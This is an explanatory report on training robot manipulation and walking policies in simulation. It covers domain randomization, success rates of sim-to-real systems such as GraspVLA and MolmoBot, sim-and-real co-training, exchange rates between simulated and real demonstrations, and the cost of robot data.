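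Someone also has to write the planner. This is fairly easy for moving a mug, because the job divides into steps such as finding it, driving to it, grasping it and putting it down. Folding a fitted sheet is much harder to plan, and the simulator would also have to model the sheet accurately. Both teams used only rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, such as doors and drawers.

### Domain randomization

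Whichever method engineers use, they rarely know the real world's exact friction, weights and lighting. In domain randomization, they train the policy in many versions of the simulation, each with different values, in the hope that reality will fall somewhere within the range. If ξ stands for one set of values and p for the distribution they come from, training now looks for the policy with the best average score across all of them:

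maximize over θ: E over ξ ~ p of J(θ; ξ)

An early success came in 2017, when Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. Many of the images looked nothing like a real room, but the detector located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

Baik and Lee's kitchens show what engineers vary today. Their objects weigh between 0.1 and 0.5 kilograms and have friction coefficients between 0.2 and 0.6. The lights range from about a third to nearly three times normal brightness, the cameras tilt by up to five degrees, and the robot can start anywhere in the room, facing any direction. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trained a robot hand by reinforcement learning, also varied the delay before sensor readings reached the policy. In tests of a robot arm, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*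 (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped much more than varying the lighting or background, although varying everything together worked best.

A wide range has a cost, though. Suppose the warehouse robot has to lift a 2-kilogram box by squeezing it between two pads. If the friction coefficient is μ, each pad can hold up μ times the squeezing force F, so the robot needs

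2μF ≥ mg, or F ≥ mg / (2μ)

A robot must squeeze a box with about 20 newtons to lift it when the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5. If engineers vary μ between 0.4 and 0.6 in training, a policy that always squeezes with 25 newtons will lift every box. Widening the range to between 0.2 and 0.8 raises the force needed for the most slippery boxes to 49 newtons. If the cardboard dents at 40 newtons, the policy must then either dent boxes or drop some, even though 20 newtons is enough at the real μ of 0.5.

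A policy can partly avoid this drawback if it can estimate the conditions while it runs. A robot hand that can sense slipping can grip a box gently at first and squeeze harder only if the box starts to slip. He and Xu describe a walking robot that estimated its conditions from its recent movements and adapted within a fraction of a second. But this only works if the sensors detect the difference in time.

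A range can also be too narrow. Cha and colleagues note that, for a policy to work on a real robot, the range should ideally include that robot's actual conditions. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first measuring the robot as accurately as is practical, then randomizing only what remains uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that even a range that includes the true value does little good if training rarely samples values near it.

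Like calibration, randomization can't make up for effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Cha and colleagues tried to address this by adding random disturbances to the forces at the robot's joints. A small neural network calculates the disturbances from the robot's current state, using random parameters that change with every attempt. The policy has to keep the robot walking despite errors that the simulator's equations don't describe. The robot, TOCABI, then walked in reality without further training, and the method handled unfamiliar conditions better than ordinary randomization did. However, the disturbances were forces on the robot's joints and body, and it isn't obvious how to apply the same method to a towel.

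### Why walking came first

In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zürich trained control policies for the robot ANYmal in simulation and transferred them directly to the real robot, which could get up after a fall. The main obstacle had been the motors, whose responses to commands are hard to describe with equations. According to *Fifty Failures a Day*, an essay on simulation by the investor jax, the team ran the real motors for four minutes and recorded over a million samples of their responses. They trained a small neural network to imitate the motors and put it in the simulator. By 2022, a four-legged robot trained in simulation could hike an Alpine trail at close to human pace. In 2024, a humanoid walked outdoors without any real-world training.

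Walking suits simulation for several reasons. A robot's feet touch little besides the ground, which is usually hard. Its legs and motors stay the same, so a few minutes of measurements remain useful in every new place. If a foot lands a centimetre off, the next step can correct the error. A robot can also walk without cameras, as TOCABI does, so its simulator doesn't have to produce realistic images.

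A robot that handles objects has none of these advantages. It has to work with objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured, it has to find them by camera, and a single slip can end the attempt. One early success was a robot hand that OpenAI trained in simulation to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube in 2019, but that hand only had to handle one object.

Training in simulation has made less progress with cloth. In a 2018 experiment described by He and Xu, a policy trained in simulation succeeded about 90 percent of the time at the easiest cloth task, but only 40 percent at folding a cloth diagonally and 47 percent at hanging it up. They conclude that, for soft objects, more randomization helps less than changing what the robot learns from the simulator, for example teaching it to recognize matching points on the fabric instead of copying whole movements.

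### Recent results with real objects

The best-known result for grasping is from *GraspVLA* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025). They generated a billion simulated images of a robot arm grasping 10,680 objects, which took 160 graphics cards ten days. They then tested the trained policy on a real arm, asking it for particular objects under ordinary conditions and with changing lights, new tablecloths, added clutter or a raised table. It succeeded in about 92 percent of 300 trials, with up to three attempts in each.

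GraspVLA picked up transparent objects in 87 percent of trials, against 10 percent for AnyGrasp, an established grasping program that depends on depth measurements, which glass and clear plastic disrupt. With common household objects, AnyGrasp was slightly better, at 100 percent to 93. GraspVLA did much worse when the job required more than a firm grip. Without any real examples, it succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts at picking out rare industrial parts. It failed all ten attempts to pick up a mug without touching the inside, and all ten attempts to take bottles in order from a tightly packed group.

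Other groups have tried harder movements. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to grasp with different robot hands, but a fixed program then did the lifting and carrying. *Demo2Skill* (2026) used 500 simulated demonstrations per task to teach picking and placing, two-handed work, and turning an object within one hand. *DEXTERA* (2026), which builds a simulation from a single image, tried three kinds of policy on six combinations of task and robot.

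| Source | Task | Real attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Grasping a named object, up to three tries | 300 | 92% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Picking up and placing objects on a table | 120 | 79% |
| *MolmoB0T* | Opening a door | 9 | 22% |
| *DexFormer 2.0* | Grasping with a hand left out of training | 25 | 68% |
| *Demo2Skill* | Three one- and two-handed tasks | 33 | 58% |
| Baik and Lee | Five kitchen tasks, in several places | 380 | 39% |
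| *DEXTERA* | Six task and robot combinations, best policy | 120 | 37% |

The success rates are hard to compare because the tasks differ so much. In Baik and Lee's tests, for example, the robot had to drive around a room to find a mug before picking it up. Hardware faults also interrupted MolmoBot's door tests. But success generally falls as the task gets longer or needs more precise contact.

Policies also succeed much less often on real robots than in simulation. MolmoBot's door-opening specialist succeeded 78 percent of the time in simulation. Baik and Lee's policy completed between 62 and 76 percent of simulated attempts at the five kitchen tasks, but 38 percent in the real mock kitchen. To look for the cause, *DEXTERA* replayed successful simulated movements on real robots, and 343 of 390 worked. That suggests the simulated physics was close enough for most of these tasks, and that the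 policies failed mainly because they responded badly to real camera images or to small differences in where objects were.

### Simulated data against real data

MolmoBot succeeded in 79 percent of the tests, compared with 39 percent for π0.5, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. But MolmoBot also uses a different, newer network, so the training data alone may not explain the gap. When Ai2's researchers used their simulated data to train a network with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, it scored 46.5 percent. That was still much better than π0 itself, so the simulated data clearly helped, but without the newer network, most of the 40-point lead over π0.5 disappeared.

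*Zero-HLM* (2026) compares the two kinds of data more directly, using a humanoid that walks to an object and then handles it. Trained on 100 real demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 46.7 percent of the time. It succeeded 43.3 percent of the time with 100 simulated demonstrations and 66.7 percent with 800. If this holds for other tasks, a simulated demonstration is nearly as useful as a real one, and a company can make far more of them.

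Baik and Lee compared their policy with a version of π0.5 that they had trained further on 200 real demonstrations of each task, all recorded in the mock kitchen.

| Test location | With 200 real demonstrations per task | Simulation only |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, as recorded | 58 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, furniture and objects moved | 26 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Mock kitchen, new backgrounds and lighting | 37 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
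| Pantry | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |
| Real home | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Real data worked better than simulated data in the room where the researchers had recorded it, but was almost useless in the pantry and the home. This difference reflects variety more than simulation, because all the real demonstrations came from one kitchen, while the simulated ones came from 100 generated houses. Figure got its robots to work in unfamiliar homes by collecting real video from a great many places. A small company can't do that, so simulation may be its only affordable way to get enough variety.

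Adding variety to simulated training data does not always improve a robot's real-world performance. When Ai2's researchers raised the number of object types in MolmoBot's training data from 10 to 100, the policy got better at picking things up in simulation, but its real-world performance soon stopped improving. Adding more simulated houses made little difference in simulation or the real world, while adding more demonstrations helped in both. A company that looked only at simulated scores could therefore spend effort on variety that doesn't help the real robot.

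### World Labs' hour-long runs

In July 2026, World Labs, a company that builds world models, reported that robots had learned complex manipulation "with zero real-world training data". The company had just taken over SceniX, whose engineers record a real task, rebuild it in simulation, and vary the objects, lighting and physics to train a policy. The tasks included several that simulators usually handle badly. One robot routed a power cord around a refrigerator, and another plugged and unplugged cables. Others moved test tubes or picked single markers and pencils out of a pile. Each of the five ran for an hour without human help.

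An hour of continuous work is better evidence than a short video, but World Labs didn't give the number of attempts or the success rates for these runs. Suppose the robot moved a test tube every 20 seconds, or 180 in the hour. If it never failed, engineers could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about 1.7 percent. A run "without intervention" could also include failures that the robot recovered from by itself. And since World Labs chose which runs to publish, there may have been less successful ones.

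These policies also had an easier job than MolmoBot in one respect, because World Labs rebuilt each task before training on it, while MolmoBot worked with objects and rooms it had never encountered. This isn't a problem for a factory that wants a robot to do the same job every day, but each new job needs another reconstruction.

### Machenta's single demonstration

Machenta, a London company that raised $40 million in October 2026, wants to avoid training a robot separately for each job. It trains one large network in simulation to learn new tasks from an example. A person then shows the robot a task once, such as packing a box, and the robot repeats it. Machenta's chief executive, Edward Johns, said the model does not use a "single pixel of real-world data", Dina (2026) reported in *Machenta’s $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data*.

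The demonstration is real data, but the network doesn't train on it. Koetsier (2026), in *UK Startup Bets $40 Million That It Can Train Robots ‘Instantly’*, describes the method as in-context learning, which language models also use. A language model given an example of a formatted address can format the next one the same way without any change to its parameters, and Machenta's network uses the demonstration like that example. Johns can therefore fairly claim that the company trains without real data, but the robot still needs one real recording for every new task.

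*SimScale* (2026) also starts with one human demonstration, but it generates a simulated dataset from it and trains a policy on that. Machenta would skip this step, which could save a factory a lot of time. In earlier experiments in Johns's laboratory, a robot needed about 30 minutes of extra data collection after the demonstration, and Johns and Vitalis Vosylius founded Machenta to remove that delay. Neither Dina nor Koetsier reports how often the robots succeed, so it is too early to tell whether one demonstration is enough for precise work.

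### Sunrise's 18 months in factories

Sunrise Robotics, a Slovenian company that raised $40 million in December 2026, already sells electronics factories a workstation with two robot arms that handles circuit boards. Engineers film the customer's existing workstation and a person doing the job, build a digital twin from the video, and train the robot in it before delivery. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Factory robots trained in virtual worlds win $40m backing* (2026) reported that Sunrise's machines had been on customers' factory floors for 18 months and that one could handle more than 1,000 parts a day. At a factory in Bedford, England, one was working within hours of its arrival, a few months after Sunrise started collecting data.

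This is good evidence that training in simulation can be part of a product that factories want, especially since several customers are now ordering more machines, but it is weaker evidence that simulation alone is enough. Sunrise chooses jobs with a fixed layout and makes special grippers and fixtures where needed, so its robots face less variation than a robot in a kitchen would. When a robot fails, it can try again, retreat to a safe position or call a person. Sunrise then turns real failures into tests for later versions of the software, so the current machines benefit from 18 months of real experience.

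Sunrise has given no failure rate, although it should be able to calculate one. A machine handling 1,000 parts a day, five days a week, would handle about 390,000 in 18 months. Even if it failed only once in 10,000 parts, it would fail about 39 times, which would provide far more information about its reliability than any of the laboratory trials could.

### The real data behind simulation-only training

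Almost all of these projects use some real data, even when no real robot recordings go directly into training the policy.

| Project | Real data |
|---|---|
| ANYmal, 2019 | Four minutes of motor measurements |
| GraspVLA | Internet photos with labelled objects; pretrained vision and language models |
| MolmoBot | A pretrained vision-language model; real pushing and lifting movements to calibrate the simulated arm |
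| SimVLA | A pretrained vision-language model; recorded arm movements for calibration |
| Demo2Skill | Videos of people doing the tasks; a policy pretrained on real robots |
| World Labs | Recordings of each robot, workplace and object; task demonstrations |
| Machenta | One demonstration of each new task |
| Sunrise | Video of each workstation and its operator; failures in factories |

The pretrained vision models are the easiest to overlook. MolmoBot starts from a network that has already learned what mugs and bowls look like from a huge number of real photographs, so it only needs simulation to learn how to move. The researchers froze the part that processes images so it would not adapt to the artificial look of the simulation. GraspVLA continued to learn from internet photos during training, which helped it grasp kinds of objects that never appeared in its simulator, such as chargers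 and swimming goggles. If Johns meant "single pixel" literally, Machenta did not learn from any real photographs, even through a pretrained model.

Calibrating a simulated robot takes little real-world data but can make it much more accurate. Baik and Lee adjusted their simulated robot to match recorded movements of the real one, then tested it on ten movements they had held back. The average error in the position of the robot's hands fell from 83 millimetres to 13. Without calibration, a policy would have practised reaching for mugs with a simulated robot that moved quite differently from the real one.

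A company can reuse most of this data or collect it cheaply, without anything like Figure's billion-dollar programme. Pretrained models are available to download, and calibration takes a few recordings for each robot. *Demo2Skill* is the exception, because its 500 simulated demonstrations per task only fine-tuned π0.5, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of real robot data. Its results therefore don't show that simulation can replace such data. *DEXTERA* suggests that this pretraining may not always matter, though. In its real-world tests, π0.5 succeeded in 36.7 percent of attempts, and ACT, a much smaller policy with no robot pretraining, succeeded in 35 percent.

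### From 79 percent to 99.9

A success rate that impresses researchers can be too low for a warehouse. As jax points out, a robot that does a job 1,000 times a day and succeeds 95 percent of the time will fail 50 times a day, and someone has to walk over and deal with each failure. Warehouses want 99.9 percent, or one failure a day. At MolmoBot's 79 percent, the robot would fail about 210 times a day, so reaching the warehouse standard would mean eliminating more than 99 percent of its failures.

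Letting the robot try again would help, but attempts often fail for the same reason. A robot that can't see a clear plastic bottle on its first try probably won't see it on the third, and it can't try again with a box it has crushed. If each attempt instead had an independent 79 percent chance of success, three attempts would leave only about 9 failures in a thousand jobs (0.208³ ≈ 0.009). GraspVLA's 92 percent already allows for up to three attempts.

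Companies can also make the job easier, as Sunrise does with its fixtures, or begin with a lower rate and improve it on site. One carmaker told jax that it would want 95 percent from a simulation company on the first real deployment, followed by manual tuning. Ai2's researchers expect that reliable robots may need data from the place where they will work, including recordings of their failures and of people stepping in to correct them.

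## Mixing simulated and real data

A company with a few hours of real recordings can train a policy on both those recordings and simulated examples, which researchers call co-training. Real data improves the simulator in Mellsop's approach, as Koetsier described it, while in co-training it also trains the policy directly.

### The combined loss

Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

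L(θ) = α·L_sim(θ) + (1 − α)·L_real(θ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, L_sim is the loss on simulated demonstrations, L_real is the loss on real ones, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each loss is the average of −log π(a|o) over all moments in the demonstrations, where π(a|o) is the probability the policy assigns to the demonstrator's command a, given the sensor readings o. Each loss falls as the policy assigns higher probabilities to the demonstrator's commands.

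The software trains on small random batches and draws each example from simulation with probability α. With α at 0.9 and a batch of 256, about 230 examples are simulated and 26 are real. According to *HyperSim* (2026), setting α to 1 means training on simulation alone, and co-training typically uses a value slightly below 1.

The best α depends on how many real and simulated demonstrations there are. Suppose engineers have 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones of similar length. If α is 0.5, each real demonstration comes up 50 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy may memorize the 20. If α is 0.99, each real demonstration comes up about half as often as each simulated one. If α is 0.999, it comes up about a twentieth as often, and the policy hardly learns from the real data.

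Maddukuri and colleagues used these numbers of demonstrations to train a humanoid to move a cup. An α of 0.99 worked best, with 95 percent success. An even split did worse, and raising α to 0.995 and 0.999 cut success to as low as 60 percent. No formula gives the right value in advance, so engineers have to try several on the real robot. Comparing five values by the researchers' usual procedure, with 20 attempts per value at each of three stages of training, takes 300 real attempts, far more than the 20 real demonstrations used for training.

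### Results from an arm and a humanoid

The researchers tried co-training on six tasks, three with a robot arm in a kitchen and three with a humanoid at a table. For each task they built a "digital cousin", a simulated scene that has the same robot, goal and kinds of object as the real one but doesn't match it exactly. Software then expanded a few human demonstrations in the simulator into 10,000 for each arm task and 1,000 for each humanoid task. They also tried adding older simulated data made without these tasks in mind, about 60,000 demonstrations for the arm and 10,000 for the humanoid.

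| Task | Real demonstrations | Real data only | With digital cousin | With cousin and older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: object into sink | 50 | 44% | 67% | 72% |
| Arm: object into cabinet | 50 | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| Arm: closing a cabinet door | 50 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid: moving a cup | 20 | 65% | 95% | 85% |
| Humanoid: moving a milk carton | 20 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Humanoid: pouring out a ball | 20 | 65% | 85% | 90% |
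| Average | | 45% | 81% | 83% |

Without the door task, the average improvement from using all the simulated data drops from 38 points to 27. The percentages are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best of three stages of training and tested some tasks only ten times per stage. But simulated data helped in all six tasks. In a separate experiment with four tasks and 4,000 simulated demonstrations, co-training beat real data alone at every size of real dataset, from 40 demonstrations to 400.

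Simulation was particularly useful for situations missing from the real demonstrations. The researchers removed every real demonstration that started with the object in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with objects placed there. Adding simulated data that included the middle raised the humanoid's success rate from 43 to 100 percent and the arm's from 11 to 28 percent.

The simulated camera had to be in roughly the right place. Success at moving the cup fell from 95 to 70 percent with the simulator's default view. Tuning the simulator's physics made no difference to that task, which suggests that a company can waste effort calibrating things that don't limit its robot's performance. The movements in the training data also mattered. When the researchers mixed older data showing one-armed tasks into training for a two-armed task, the humanoid tried to use one arm and almost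 always failed.

### How many simulated examples equal one real one

An improvement from adding simulated data doesn't show how much real data the simulation replaced. In *DreamFAR* (2026), adding 75 simulated demonstrations to 75 real ones nearly doubled a robot's success rate at putting bags of chips in a basket, to 63 percent. Another 75 real demonstrations might have raised it by more or by less. Estimating how many simulated demonstrations can replace a real one requires results for different amounts of both.

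*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for a two-armed robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot. The researchers started with π0.5 and trained it further on only real or only simulated demonstrations. They tested each policy 50 times per task on the real robot. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Demonstrations per task | Choosing by colour | Choosing by size | Grasping targets | Organizing items | Average |
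|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.445 |
| 500 real | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.615 |
| 500 simulated | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.478 |
| 1,500 simulated | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.775 |

The average for 500 real demonstrations lies between the two simulated averages. If the score rises in a straight line between them, the number of simulated demonstrations needed to match 500 real ones is

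500 + 1,000 × (0.615 − 0.478) / (0.775 − 0.478) ≈ 960

or about 1.9 simulated demonstrations for each real one. The same calculation in the other direction gives almost the same answer, with 500 simulated demonstrations matching about 258 real ones. For the individual tasks, the rate ranges from 1.4 for organizing items to 2.3 for grasping. With only 50 attempts behind each score, these differences between tasks may be noise, but a rate of around two is a reasonable estimate for this robot and simulator. The scores were still rising at 1,500, so the experiment doesn't show where simulation stops helping.

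Other simulators give very different rates. In *DemoFoundry*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rebuild a scene from a photograph and write a program to do the task there. A video model then made the simulated footage look real without changing the robot's movements or commands. They tested the policies π0.5 and Diffusion Policy, a smaller network they trained from scratch, on a real two-armed robot. Each result in the table comes from 90 attempts, 30 each at placing a can in a tray, stacking blocks and putting a pen in a holder.

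| Demonstrations per task | Diffusion Policy | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated | 12% | 28% |
| 50 repainted | 47% | 60% |
| 50 real | 49% | 62% |
| 50 real and 100 simulated | 48% | 63% |
| 50 real and 100 repainted | 72% | 82% |

Adding 100 ordinary simulated demonstrations to 50 real ones barely helped, so at that scale there is no exchange rate between the two. Repainted demonstrations were worth nearly as much as real ones. When the researchers trained π0.5 on repainted data alone, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations gave 42, 60, 78 and 86 percent success. By interpolation, about 56 repainted demonstrations would match 50 real ones, or about 1.1 repainted demonstrations per real one. The mixture in the last row did about as well as 156 repainted demonstrations would alone, so its 50 real demonstrations were again worth about 56 repainted ones. Each result comes from 90 attempts, so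 the close agreement between the two estimates is partly luck.

Maddukuri and colleagues also repainted simulated video. Their results suggest that realistic images matter most when there are few demonstrations, which helps explain why ordinary simulation failed here but worked for them. With 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, repainting raised success from 48 to 70 percent. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy reached 95 percent with or without repainting.

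*DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) found a less favourable ratio of simulated to real demonstrations. The researchers filmed a workspace, rebuilt it in simulation and used a planner to generate demonstrations. π0.5 put a block in a bowl in 14 of 15 attempts after training on 1,000 of these, compared with 13 of 15 after training on 100 real demonstrations. This suggests that it may take as many as ten simulated demonstrations to match one real one. The generated movements included unnecessary wrist rotations, which the researchers think made each demonstration less useful. Maddukuri and colleagues' two-armed task gives a similar upper limit. Fifty extra real demonstrations raised success from 15 to 30 percent, while 1,000 simulated ones raised it to 50 percent. If the early simulated demonstrations helped at least as much as the later ones, it took no more than about nine to match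 one real demonstration.

These rates leave out the real data used to build the simulator. *DemoFoundry*'s video model learned to repaint from 1,884 real robot videos paired with simulated copies, about 25 hours of footage if each camera is counted separately. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports that data from its world model trained policies about as well as the same amount of real data, a rate of one to one, but the world model itself also learned from real recordings. The rate is useful to a company that can reuse such a model for many tasks, but for a single task it understates how much real data simulation needs.

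### Where more simulation stops helping

In Maddukuri and colleagues' cup task, success rose from 73 to 85 percent when they doubled the simulated demonstrations from 100 to 200, but the next 800 added only 10 points. *DemoFoundry* shows a similar slowdown. Doubling the repainted demonstrations from 25 to 50, and again to 100, raised π0.5's success by 18 points each time, but doubling them to 200 added only 8. In *DREAM*, SmolVLA, a smaller model than π0.5, succeeded in one of 15 attempts at packing two pieces of fruit, and going beyond 500 generated demonstrations didn't help.

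The gains from adding real demonstrations can also level off. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), π0.5 stopped improving after 25 real demonstrations and ACT after 100, although the researchers plan further tests to check whether they trained too little on the larger sets.

A policy sometimes stops learning from simulation because its demonstrations repeat the same scenes. *Real2Worlds2Real* generated more and more demonstrations of stacking cups in the same set of simulated scenes, and success levelled off. When it kept the number of demonstrations at 1,000 but spread them over more scenes, from 10 up to 1,000, success in unfamiliar scenes kept improving. A company whose policy has stopped learning from simulation should probably try new scenes before it pays for more recordings.

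Extra simulated data can also make a policy worse. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose which simulated demonstrations to use. They start with recordings of a real robot succeeding at the task. For each simulated demonstration, they estimate whether giving it slightly more weight in training would make the policy more likely to repeat those successes. They keep the demonstrations that would help, but avoid redundant ones. On three real tasks, co-training with the selected demonstrations beat co-training with all of them by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points. The selection also beat a random subset of the same size, so the benefit didn't come just from using less simulation. A few real successes can therefore help identify which simulated demonstrations to use.

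In some cases, only more real data helps. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 policies for a robot that pushes an object across a table, in over 800 real trials. Adding simulated data improved performance until it reached a plateau, and adding real data raised the plateau. For some policies, no amount of simulated data may be enough. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), going from equal amounts of real and simulated data to five times as much simulated data raised Diffusion Policy's success rate from 60 to 80 percent on one task and from 30 to 50 percent on another. Another policy, ACT, failed every attempt at both tasks with every mixture.

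### Levine's argument against substitutes

In his July 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, the Berkeley roboticist who doubts that human video can replace robot data, extended that doubt to simulation and recordings from hand-held grippers. All three let researchers avoid collecting data with real robots. Levine calls them sporks, after the utensil that substitutes for both a spoon and a fork but does neither job very well.

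Training on a substitute for real robot data helps a policy only where the behaviour it learns also works on the real robot. A weak model may not detect the difference between simulated and real images, so it behaves the same way in both. A stronger model can tell them apart and learn separate behaviour for each, so less of what it learns in simulation carries over to the robot. Engineers can try to hide the difference, but Levine argues that this also hides information that would have helped the model. Substitutes therefore become more limiting as models improve. Levine accepts them as a supplement to real robot data, so his disagreement with Mellsop is mainly about whether simulation can supply most of the data.

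Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Antioch has the opposite interest. One reader of the essay complained that calling real-world data the best training data was a tautology, and that the useful question was how much of it a robot needs. Levine replied that many readers had called the argument obvious, about half meaning obviously right and half obviously wrong.

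World Labs makes the main case for simulation, arguing that engineers can collect real data only in situations they can stage, repeat and run safely, while simulation has no such limits. It adds that engineers can correct the simulator as real results come in. Another of Levine's readers went further and suggested that simulators might improve faster than models learn to tell them from reality.

### What the experiments say about it

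Wei and colleagues tested part of Levine's argument by checking whether their policies had learned to distinguish simulation from reality. The best ones had, as Levine would expect, but they also performed well on the real robot, and some visual difference between simulated and real images helped. A policy that can distinguish the two can learn, for example, that objects slide a little further in one, and still apply everything else it has learned to both. Without any real examples, though, it can't learn what to do differently in reality, so Levine's argument is much stronger against training on simulation alone than against co-training.

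If Levine is right about stronger models, they should also gain less from simulation, but the results are mixed. In *DemoFoundry*, adding 100 repainted demonstrations to the real ones raised Diffusion Policy's success by 23 points and π0.5's by 20, which is too small a difference to mean much. In *DREAM*, the stronger π0.5 made better use of generated data than SmolVLA did. A 2025 driving paper, also called *SimScale* but unrelated to the robot-arm work, offers some support for Levine. With 10,000 real driving scenes, simulated data raised the benchmark score by 22.4 percent for a policy with a small image network and 12.1 percent for one with a larger network, though the larger network may just have had less room to improve. As the real data grew to 100,000 scenes, the gains stayed about as large, which is evidence against the view that simulation becomes useless once real data is plentiful.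 A proper test would train several sizes of the same model on the same mixture and measure how much each gains from the simulated part.

For narrow jobs, simulated data can do more than supplement real data. The robot-arm paper *SimScale* compared policies trained on its simulated data with policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task, for jobs such as hanging a mug on a rack and putting a charger in a drawer. The policies trained on simulated data did better, even though the real demonstrations included three of the five sets of objects in the test. But 60 demonstrations is a small amount of real data, and Levine is mostly concerned with general-purpose models trained on far more.

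None of these experiments tests the claim about rare and dangerous cases. They measure success at ordinary tasks, usually in 10 to 50 attempts, so they would seldom include an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. The argument for simulating such events is still strong, because a rough simulation of a person reaching in front of a moving arm is better than none. There is more direct evidence for recalibration, but the results depend on what engineers correct. In Maddukuri and colleagues' experiments, moving the simulated camera improved results a great deal, while adjusting the physics did nothing.

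### Physical Intelligence and real robot data

Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Physical Intelligence aims to build general-purpose models that could in principle control any robot. The company trains mainly on real robot data. According to Sequoia Capital's 2026 summary of its approach, *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence researchers Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg put real-world deployment first and use reinforcement learning from the robots' own experience to go beyond what imitation can teach. On the podcast Automated, Levine also emphasized collecting the right real-world data and building robots that improve through use.

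These descriptions of a strategy don't compare it with simulation. Simulation researchers provide better evidence, because so many of them start with π0.5. In *DemoFoundry*, π0.5 beat Diffusion Policy by 10 to 16 points with every kind of training data. Some of that advantage may come from its design, but its training on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data probably helped. If the 50 real demonstrations lasted about 30 seconds each, they added only 25 minutes to that total. The two-to-one exchange rate from *Genie Sim 3.0* also depends on a model trained on that much real data. It applies to adapting a model that can already control a robot, and a company starting from random parameters might get a much worse rate.

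That experience doesn't always carry over to new places. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), researchers pretrained a policy on simulated and human demonstrations, then trained it further on 80 real robot demonstrations. π0.5, trained on the same 80, did about as well in familiar scenes but worse in unfamiliar ones. Pretraining first may also work better than mixing all three kinds of data in a single stage. It succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for mixing, although with 20 attempts each the difference could be chance.

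### Training, calibration and testing

A single total for real data combines recordings to train the policy, measurements for the simulator, and attempts on the real robot to test the result. Simulated training examples reduce only the number of recordings needed.

| Project | Real data for training | For the simulator | For testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues, cup task | 20 demonstrations | Approximate camera position | 60 attempts per policy |
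| Wang and colleagues | 50 demonstrations per task | Scene photos and camera measurements; 1,884 videos for the repainting model | 30 attempts per task and policy |
| Sato and colleagues, generated data | None for the task | A short video, object photos and camera measurements | 15 attempts per task and policy |
| World Labs, cube handover | Varied by policy | Recordings of the robot, objects and workplace | 100 attempts per policy version |

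Wang and colleagues used 150 real demonstrations across their three tasks. Their main comparison took 900 real attempts because they tested two policies with five kinds of training data. A company developing one product would test fewer combinations at a time, but it would keep making new versions to test.

The amounts of data needed for training, calibration and testing also grow for different reasons. Training data stays useful as long as the robot and its tasks don't change much, but a new site may need new calibration, and each new version of the policy needs its own tests.

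Real test results can also help calibrate a simulator. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* describes a plan to run 86 trained policies in a simulated copy of the workspace and compare the results with the existing real ones. If the two agree, the simulator can supply hundreds of extra tests for each policy. Engineers can also train a policy on a failure they found in a test, but they then need a fresh test to show that the policy has learned more than that one case.

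Suppose the company building the warehouse robot planned to record 500 real demonstrations, and *Genie Sim 3.0*'s rate of about two simulated demonstrations to one real one applies. The company could replace 250 of its recordings with 500 simulated ones. If the customer wants a failure rate below one in a thousand, the company still needs about 3,000 real lifts without a failure to show it. Its total falls by 7 percent, from 3,500 real lifts to 3,250, not counting any measurements it makes for the simulator.

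## What simulation and real data cost, and who is paying

Replacing 250 real recordings with 500 simulated ones saves money only if the simulator costs less than the recordings would have. The $32 million and the $1 billion in Koetsier's column don't show whether it does. Investors paid the $32 million for shares in Antioch, a software supplier, while the $1 billion is a robot maker's budget for data and compute. A company training on simulated data would have to pay for compute too, so the ratio of the two sums, about 31, doesn't measure how much cheaper simulation is than real data.

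### The price of an hour

Many of the public prices for robot data come from China. In November 2026, *时薪10元补贴背后*, an investigation by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, put the price of an hour of teleoperation at 500 to 1,000 yuan. An hour of data recorded without a robot, which includes egocentric video, sold for 100 to 300 yuan. Prices elsewhere can be much higher. The data company Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data, according to the Miami Herald.

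| One hour of | 2026 price |
|---|---|
| Egocentric video and similar data, China | $15 to $45 |
| Teleoperation, China | $75 to $150 |
| Robot training data from Encord | Up to $1,000 |
| One rented graphics processor (GPU) | $2 to $3 |

(The yuan prices are converted at about 6.7 to the dollar.)

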